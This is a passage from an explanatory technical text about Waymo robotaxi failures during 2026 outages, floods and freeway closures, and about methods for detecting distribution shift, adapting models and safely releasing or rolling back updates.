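*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing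 such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car independently.

Waymo paused its service during the outage and later gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some human checks. The company therefore has to show that the cars' own decisions at those intersections are good enough.

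### Floodwater and closed lanes

Waymo's other failures in 2026 occurred at different stages of noticing, judging and acting. The most direct evidence comes from two recall reports that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floodwater and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction. Press reports cover the events of November.

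| Event | What the cars detected | What they did | Limits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April | Water that might be impassable | Slowed but drove on | Weather restrictions and map changes |
| Phoenix freeways, April | Did not recognise ramp-closure signs | Entered construction zones | Temporary freeway restrictions |
| Bay Area freeways, May | Missed the construction zone, or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Freeway restrictions until a software update in June |
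| Freeways, October and November | Not clear from the public accounts | Entered closed lanes | Restrictions on 6 November, then no driverless freeway trips |
| San Francisco storm, November | Not clear from the public accounts | Some stopped in flooded streets | Service pauses, including one before the next storms |

The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected the water and continued at reduced speed. The failure was in the car's response, so a better detector would not have helped. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, but it had no final remedy when it submitted the report. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta despite the restrictions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

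Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five Waymo robotaxis got stuck in floodwater in San Francisco on 18 November, and that operators tried for half an hour before moving one of them to the right-hand lane. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms. Suspending service in advance keeps cars from blocking flooded intersections, but a false alarm in the forecast leaves the whole region without service for a day.

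The freeway failures are harder to explain. Six cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and brought software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The incidents started again in the autumn, with eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three happened after Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, a date given in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Hogan, in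 *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police cars weave slowly across all the lanes in such a "traffic break", which confuses even human drivers the first time they see it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets. A recall of 4,488 vehicles followed. By the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. This restriction is crude, but it is easier to verify than a claim that the cars will recognise every closure.

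Some Waymo cars stopped correctly but started again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In another case, a car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop, but drove on after passing traffic hid the officer, and hit another vehicle. Waymo has updated the software for both problems. However, most of the school-bus violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the school-bus fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A fallback therefore needs a tested rule for when to resume, and losing sight of the reason for stopping should not be enough.

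### Crash rates and unknown causes

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Its crash rate per mile is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California by 19 November, but that figure doesn't account for how much more Waymo drives than its competitors.

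A system can have a low crash rate and still have a serious weakness in rare conditions. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week in the spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. At that rate, the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn amount to at most one in about 260,000 trips, though the rate among freeway trips must be higher. None caused a collision or injury, so they don't appear in crash statistics, but they still put road workers at risk. To learn whether its freeway restrictions work, a company should count entries into closed lanes per freeway mile, as well as crashes.

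Comparisons with human drivers also depend on where and when the miles were driven. If Waymo suspends service in a storm while other drivers stay on the road, a fair comparison would leave out the human crashes in that storm. The pause may still be the right decision, but it isn't evidence that the cars would drive more safely than people in heavy rain.

Public records rarely show whether a learned component was at fault. Waymo left the cause field blank in both the flood report and the freeway construction report. A car might miss a closed lane because a neural network failed to recognise the cones, because a map was out of date or because an engineer had given another hazard too much priority. The June remedy changed recognition, priorities, speed, route planning and remote assistance together, so even a complete success would not have revealed the cause. To find the cause, investigators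 would need a log of what each car detected, which component chose its action and which software version it was running.

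## Finding out what changed and updating the system

Engineers can use a log to explain one car's mistake. But when a rule starts doing worse across a plant or fleet, they have to compare many cases from before and after the decline. They need to find out whether the mix of inputs has changed or the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, because each problem needs a different repair.

### Splitting a rise in failures

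Suppose plant 2 has not yet serviced any pumps, and 26% of them fail within a year, compared with 10% of unserviced pumps in plant 1. In plant 2, 60% of pumps carry a heavy load, compared with 20% in plant 1. Heavily loaded pumps fail 40% of the time in plant 2 and 30% of the time in plant 1. Lightly loaded pumps fail 5% of the time in both plants.

An analyst can divide the 16-point rise between load and the changed relation by applying each change separately. With plant 2's loads and plant 1's failure rates, 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20% of pumps would fail. With plant 1's loads and plant 2's failure rates, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12% would fail.

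| Order | Points assigned to load | Points assigned to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Load changes first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 26 − 20 = 6 |
| Relation changes first | 26 − 12 = 14 | 12 − 10 = 2 |

The split depends on the order because the changes interact. The higher failure rate affects only heavily loaded pumps, so it has three times the effect when those pumps make up 60% of the plant as when they make up 20%. The new loads alone would add 10 points, and the new failure rate alone would add 2. The other 4 points appear only when both change, so they count toward whichever change comes second.

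You can't choose the right order by collecting more data, but you can often choose it based on the decision you need to make. Plant 2 would have 6 fewer failures per 100 pumps if engineers could bring heavily loaded pumps back to their old failure rate, or 14 fewer if they could return to plant 1's loads instead. These reductions add up to 20 rather than 16 because both include the shared 4 points.

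Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the relation between inputs and outcomes on a mix of inputs that both settings share. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in their study of tabular data, used a version that weights each input in proportion to pq / (p + q), where p and q are how common the input is in each setting. For the pumps, 36% of the shared mix is heavily loaded. Moving from plant 1's loads to the shared mix adds 4 points, switching to the new failure rates on that mix adds 3.6, and moving to plant 2's loads adds 8.4. This split is also a convention, but it compares failure rates only at loads that both plants have.

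Failures can rise without a model getting worse. A model that predicts risk from load would have predicted a 20% failure rate for plant 2's pumps, so only the 6 percentage points above that are prediction error.

### Detecting a changed relation

Detecting a changed relation requires observed outcomes, often many. With about 170 unserviced, heavily loaded pumps, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 30% to 40%.

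With dozens of sensor readings, few pumps are alike enough to compare directly. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to guess which dataset a case came from. One sees only the inputs, and the other sees the inputs and the outcome. If the outcome improves the guess, the relation between inputs and outcome must differ between the datasets. The score is

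D = CE(Z | X) − CE(Z | X, Y),

where Z is the dataset and CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for poor probability forecasts, measured on held-out cases. With ideal classifiers, D is zero whenever only the inputs have changed. The method needs outcomes from both datasets.

A common alternative is to train a model on each dataset and test it on the other. In one of Oda's experiments, the relation stayed the same while the inputs moved apart, yet that score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 because each model had to extrapolate. D stayed within 0.002 of zero. Across 202 pairs of datasets, D ranked every pair with a changed relation above every pair with only changed inputs. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity did equally well on these pairs but became unreliable with 64 or more inputs, while the two-classifier method still worked with 256.

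If the datasets' inputs barely overlap, the first classifier can already identify which dataset an example came from, so adding the outcome can improve the classification only a little. A low score is then inconclusive, and Oda recommends deferring the decision.

A change can also be expensive even when the score is low. For the two plants, ideal classifiers would give D = 0.0016, because a single failure is weak evidence of which plant a pump came from. That is within the range the method produced when the relation had not changed. Yet the higher failure rate costs plant 2 an average of $6,000 per pump. An engineer should therefore also compare failure rates directly for any group that matters to the decision.

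Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, add formal tests. To test whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, they fit one model of the outcome to both datasets and use it to simulate new outcomes for the target cases. They then check whether the real outcomes differ from the source data more than the simulated ones do. The false alarm rate stays near its chosen level only if the fitted model is good.

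### Which shifts dominate in tabular data

WhyShift, the benchmark built by Liu, Wang and colleagues, attributed most large losses of accuracy between places to a changed relation. The share varied a lot between individual cases, which the researchers picked to show a range:

| Prediction and move | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Severe traffic accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
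| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| High income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs of distributions in its August 2025 revision. Changed relations were still the most common kind of shift. Robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones, and model type and tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

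Results from TableShift, which supplied most of the tasks in the 16-task comparison of causal inputs, seem to support a different conclusion. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 tasks. Accuracy fell more where the overall frequency of the outcome had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The drop had no clear relation to the paper's measures of change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcome. No method eliminated the drop, and methods designed for robustness mostly reduced it by being less accurate in the original setting.

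The two results are compatible because the frequency of the outcome can change when the inputs change, the relation changes, or both, as in plant 2. Accuracy can then fall even if what the model has learned stays the same. For example, a model that predicts survival for every unserviced pump is 90% accurate in plant 1 and 74% in plant 2. The benchmarks also use different shifts, and neither includes machines. WhyShift mostly compares places, while many TableShift tasks compare groups, such as patients with different types of insurance.

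### Choosing a repair

| What changed | What the engineer needs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs | Inputs from the new setting | Reweight the old data |
| How common each outcome is, while each outcome still comes with the same inputs | The new frequency of the outcome | Recalibrate with Bayes' rule |
| The level of risk, but not the order of cases | Some new outcomes | Recalibrate against them |
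| A variable that nobody recorded | That variable, with outcomes | Measure it and refit the model |
| The relation for one kind of case | New outcomes for those cases | Collect them and correct the model there |
| The relation for most cases | Many new outcomes under each action | Retrain |

Reweighting plant 1's records to match plant 2's loads gives a failure rate of 20%, which leaves 6 points of plant 2's 26% rate unexplained. Multiplying every prediction by 26/20 would correct the average, but it would predict 6.5% for lightly loaded pumps, which fail at 5%, and 39% for heavily loaded ones, which fail at 40%. Recalibrating each group separately would be more accurate here.

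Bayes' rule can correct a system's predictions after a change such as a bad batch of bearings. Suppose the share of defective bearings rises from 2% to 8%, and defective bearings vibrate as they did before. This multiplies the odds of a defect at any reading by about 4.3, so a reading that used to mean a 20% chance of a defect now means a 52% chance. If the new defects vibrate differently, this correction is wrong.

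A missing variable can also cause errors in fault diagnosis. A damaged bearing produces vibration at a frequency proportional to the shaft's speed. For one common design, this is about 3.6 times the shaft frequency for outer-ring damage and 5.4 times for inner-ring damage. Outer-ring damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute and inner-ring damage at 1,000 therefore both appear at about 90 hertz. A classifier trained on vibration frequencies at the higher speed would mistake inner-ring damage at the lower speed for outer-ring damage, and reweighting its training data would not help. Dividing each vibration frequency by the shaft frequency restores a stable relation, as long as the plant records the shaft's speed.

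Which variable to add depends on where the model will be used. When Liu, Wang and colleagues moved a model from California to Puerto Rico, adding English proficiency recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it brought no significant improvement for the move from California to South Dakota.

One way to decide where to collect outcomes is to train a model in each place, weight both models towards the shared mix of inputs, and use a small decision tree to describe the cases where they disagree. In an income example, these were mostly college-educated people in jobs such as business and education. Adding 250 labelled cases from that group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random ones. At plant 2, a random sample of 250 pumps would include about 150 heavily loaded ones, and the estimate of the failure rate for heavily loaded pumps would have a standard error of 4 percentage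 points. Sampling 250 heavily loaded pumps instead would reduce it to 3.1.

If a separate model is trained on a few new cases, its predictions may differ from the old model's only because of noise. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, instead keep the old model and learn a correction that uses as few inputs as possible. Applying this method to COVID-19 records, they found that respiratory failure had become less strongly associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. For the pumps, the correction would involve only load. That would not prove that load itself had become more damaging, because an abrasive fluid that harms only heavily loaded pumps would produce the same correction.

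*Who Experiences Large Model Decay and Why?* (2025) describes a similar search, first for subgroups with a large fall in performance and then for the variables that explain the fall.

Plant 2 needs outcomes for both serviced and unserviced pumps before it retrains the rule, because even a correct failure rate for unserviced pumps is not enough to decide on service. If service still lowers the failure rate for heavily loaded pumps to 12%, compared with 40% without service, its benefit is now 28 points. If the fluid ruins new seals and 36% of these pumps fail after service, the benefit is 4 points and service loses money.

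### Adapting with a few labels

A few new outcomes can help if the old model is a good starting point. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 transfers of a model from one US state to another, across three census prediction tasks. They wrote each person's record as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled cases from the new state.

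For predicting public health insurance, the extra training improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 moves and 5.4 points over the 500 worst. The gains were larger where the relation had changed more. On two of the three tasks, training on 32 labelled cases and using the other 32 to choose the model's settings also worked better than using all 64 to choose settings.

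The version without extra training also used 32 labelled cases to choose its settings, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with no labels. Thirty-two outcomes would also be too few to start from scratch. The failure rate among 32 heavily loaded pumps would have a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. The extra training works by adjusting the existing model.

### Updating during operation

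Test-time adaptation usually updates a model from new inputs, without waiting for outcomes. One form recalculates the averages used to scale the inputs, which can correct for a camera whose images have become darker. But it can also remove information that the decision needs. Suppose a plant services any pump whose load is more than 20 percentage points above the plant's average. If the average rises from 50% of capacity to 70%, the threshold rises from 70% to 90%. A pump at 80% is then no longer serviced, although it wears out as fast as before.

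Another form adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. This can help with photographs, because a clear picture of a cat has one right label. But it is harmful when the outcome depends partly on chance. A model that correctly gives a pump a 40% risk of failure can become more confident by lowering that estimate towards 0%, which makes the pump look safe. Repeated updates can reinforce such mistakes until the model gives every input the same answer. Both forms miss a change that affects only outcomes, as does a drift alarm that monitors only inputs.

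Online retraining uses outcomes as they arrive, so its main problem is how quickly to discard old data. Suppose the delivery robot estimates its braking strength and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new measurement. The pavement becomes wet, and the true deceleration drops from 3 to 1 metre per second squared. If the robot closes 10% of the gap each time, it needs 29 stops to come within 0.1 of the new value. If it closes 50%, it needs 5 stops, but random measurement errors affect the estimate about 2.5 times as much. The robot can use a large step after a drift alarm and a small one otherwise, but it should keep to its lower speed until the estimate settles.

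### Tracking which mechanism shifted

A robot that brakes badly might be on wet pavement or have worn brakes. Wet pavement is part of the current state and may end at the next corner. Worn brakes change how the robot responds everywhere. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give a way to plan under both kinds of uncertainty. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the full state and keeps a belief about it, meaning a probability for each possibility. In the causal version, the agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) about the state s and the shift σ. After action a and observation o′, it updates this belief by

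b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o′) Σ b(s, σ) T(s′ | s, a; σ),

where the sum is over the earlier states s. T gives the probability of the next state under shift σ, and O is 1 if that state fits the observation and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that the pavement is wet and a 5% belief that its brakes are worn. The chance of a long stop is 5% if neither is true and 80% otherwise. After one long stop, the belief in wet pavement rises to 50% and the belief in worn brakes to 25%. The robot then enters a covered passage that it knows is dry and makes another long stop. The belief in worn brakes rises to 84%, so the robot should call for a repair instead of waiting for the rain to end.

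The robot has to hold the two beliefs jointly because evidence about one changes the other. If it had learned after the first stop that the pavement there was dry, its belief in worn brakes would have risen to 46%, whereas learning that the pavement was wet would have brought that belief back down to 5%.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, even when the shift is unknown, the expected reward of any fixed plan is a linear function of the joint belief. The value of the best plan is therefore the maximum of a set of linear functions, a form that existing POMDP algorithms rely on. The paper contains no experiments, and adding possible shifts makes the planning problem larger even though its form stays the same.

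Observations also can't distinguish between some shifts. Suppose someone alters a fair coin so that it lands heads 75% of the time. The change might turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both explanations fit the new frequency exactly. And if the developer never listed a shift as a possibility, its starting probability is zero, and no observation can raise it.

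### How three algorithms recovered from the same shifts

Wibowo and colleagues tested recovery with an agent that looks for a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. They trained it with three common reinforcement-learning algorithms. DQN learns the value of each action and reuses stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn from experience gathered by the current policy. After 250 episodes, they changed one part of the task and let the agent keep learning for another 150. They repeated each experiment five times.

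Their recovery score is

√(F × E) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − E)],

where E is the success rate at the end, F combines the average success rates before and after the change, T is the recovery time, H is the length of the period after the change, and G is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's view moves by one cell in each direction | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
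| Obstacles start to move | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| The agent starts from a different side | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Rounding affects the choice of action | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The rewards change | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

When the obstacles started to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 96% before the change to 91% at the end, while PPO's fell from 73% to 40%. When the view moved, DQN ended at 61% and PPO at 90%. An engineer who tested only one of these changes could easily choose the wrong algorithm for the other. With five runs each, though, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

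Both F and recovery time can mislead. Good performance before the change raises F, so DQN's F was 64% even though it averaged only 44% after its view moved. With moving obstacles, recovery took an average of 84 episodes for PPO and 91 for DQN, although PPO's final performance was far lower. This can happen because a run counts as needing no recovery if its success rate never drops below its earlier average, however low that was.

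The researchers also report the immediate effect of each change, but they average success over the last 50 episodes. One new episode can move that average by at most 2 points, so the measure can't reveal a sudden collapse. For a real robot, the number of failures before recovery would be more useful than any of these scores.

### Late outcomes and forgotten conditions

Pump failures take up to a year to appear, and retraining too early can reverse the conclusion. If failures occur at a steady rate, about 12% of plant 2's unserviced heavily loaded pumps will fail in the first three months. A company that counted every pump still running as a success would conclude that these pumps had become safer than plant 1's, which fail at 30% a year. If it used only pumps with a final outcome, its data would contain only failures.

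The right comparison is with plant 1's pumps after three months, when about 8.5% had failed. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 560 pumps, compared with 170 after a year. Measuring seal wear might give an earlier answer, but only if wear leads to failure in the same way in both plants.

Retraining on recent data can also erase skills that the system will need again. If the delivery robot retrains each month on the last three months of trips, its training data in October will contain no ice. Mixing old winter trips into every update would prevent this. But old data can hide a real change. If the company combines data on 1,000 heavily loaded pumps that fail at 30% with data on 100 newer ones that fail at 40%, the model will learn a rate of 30.9%. Old cases are worth keeping at full weight only if their conditions may return or if the model has an input that distinguishes them from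 current conditions.

Another option is to keep a model for each recurring condition and reuse it when that condition returns. On INSECTS, a dataset with documented temperature changes, Oda's score was between 0.13 and 0.24 across those changes and at most 0.03 between separate periods with the same conditions. A system could use such a score to choose between an old model and a new one, once it has some outcomes from the current period.

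### Releasing and reversing an update

An update is a new decision rule, so it needs testing before release. A cautious company would follow these steps:

1. Save the current model together with its data processing, thresholds and software version.
2. Test the update on recent outcomes that it did not train on, and on a fixed set of older conditions such as ice.
3. Run the update alongside the current rule without letting it act, and have engineers examine the cases where the two disagree.
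4. Use it at a few sites, with limits set in advance for failures and other harm.
5. Expand it gradually, and return to the saved version if it exceeds a limit.

Running the updated rule without acting on its decisions reveals unexpected decisions, but not their results. If the new rule would skip a service that the old rule orders, the company still performs the service and doesn't see what would have happened without it. The limited release in the fourth step provides these missing outcomes, and choosing its pumps at random keeps the comparison fair.

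Rolling back the software doesn't undo the effects of its earlier decisions. Suppose a faulty update stops the servicing of 500 heavily loaded pumps at plant 2, and the company reverses it after three months. By then, about 60 pumps will have failed and others will be badly worn. Trying the update on 50 pumps first would have reduced the expected number of failures to 6.

The saved version may also be unsuitable by then. A model trained on images from the old camera may not work on images from the new one, and the rule that worked before a change of fluid may now waste money. The company should test the old version under current conditions too, and keep a simple fallback, such as the engineers' schedule, in case neither version is good enough.
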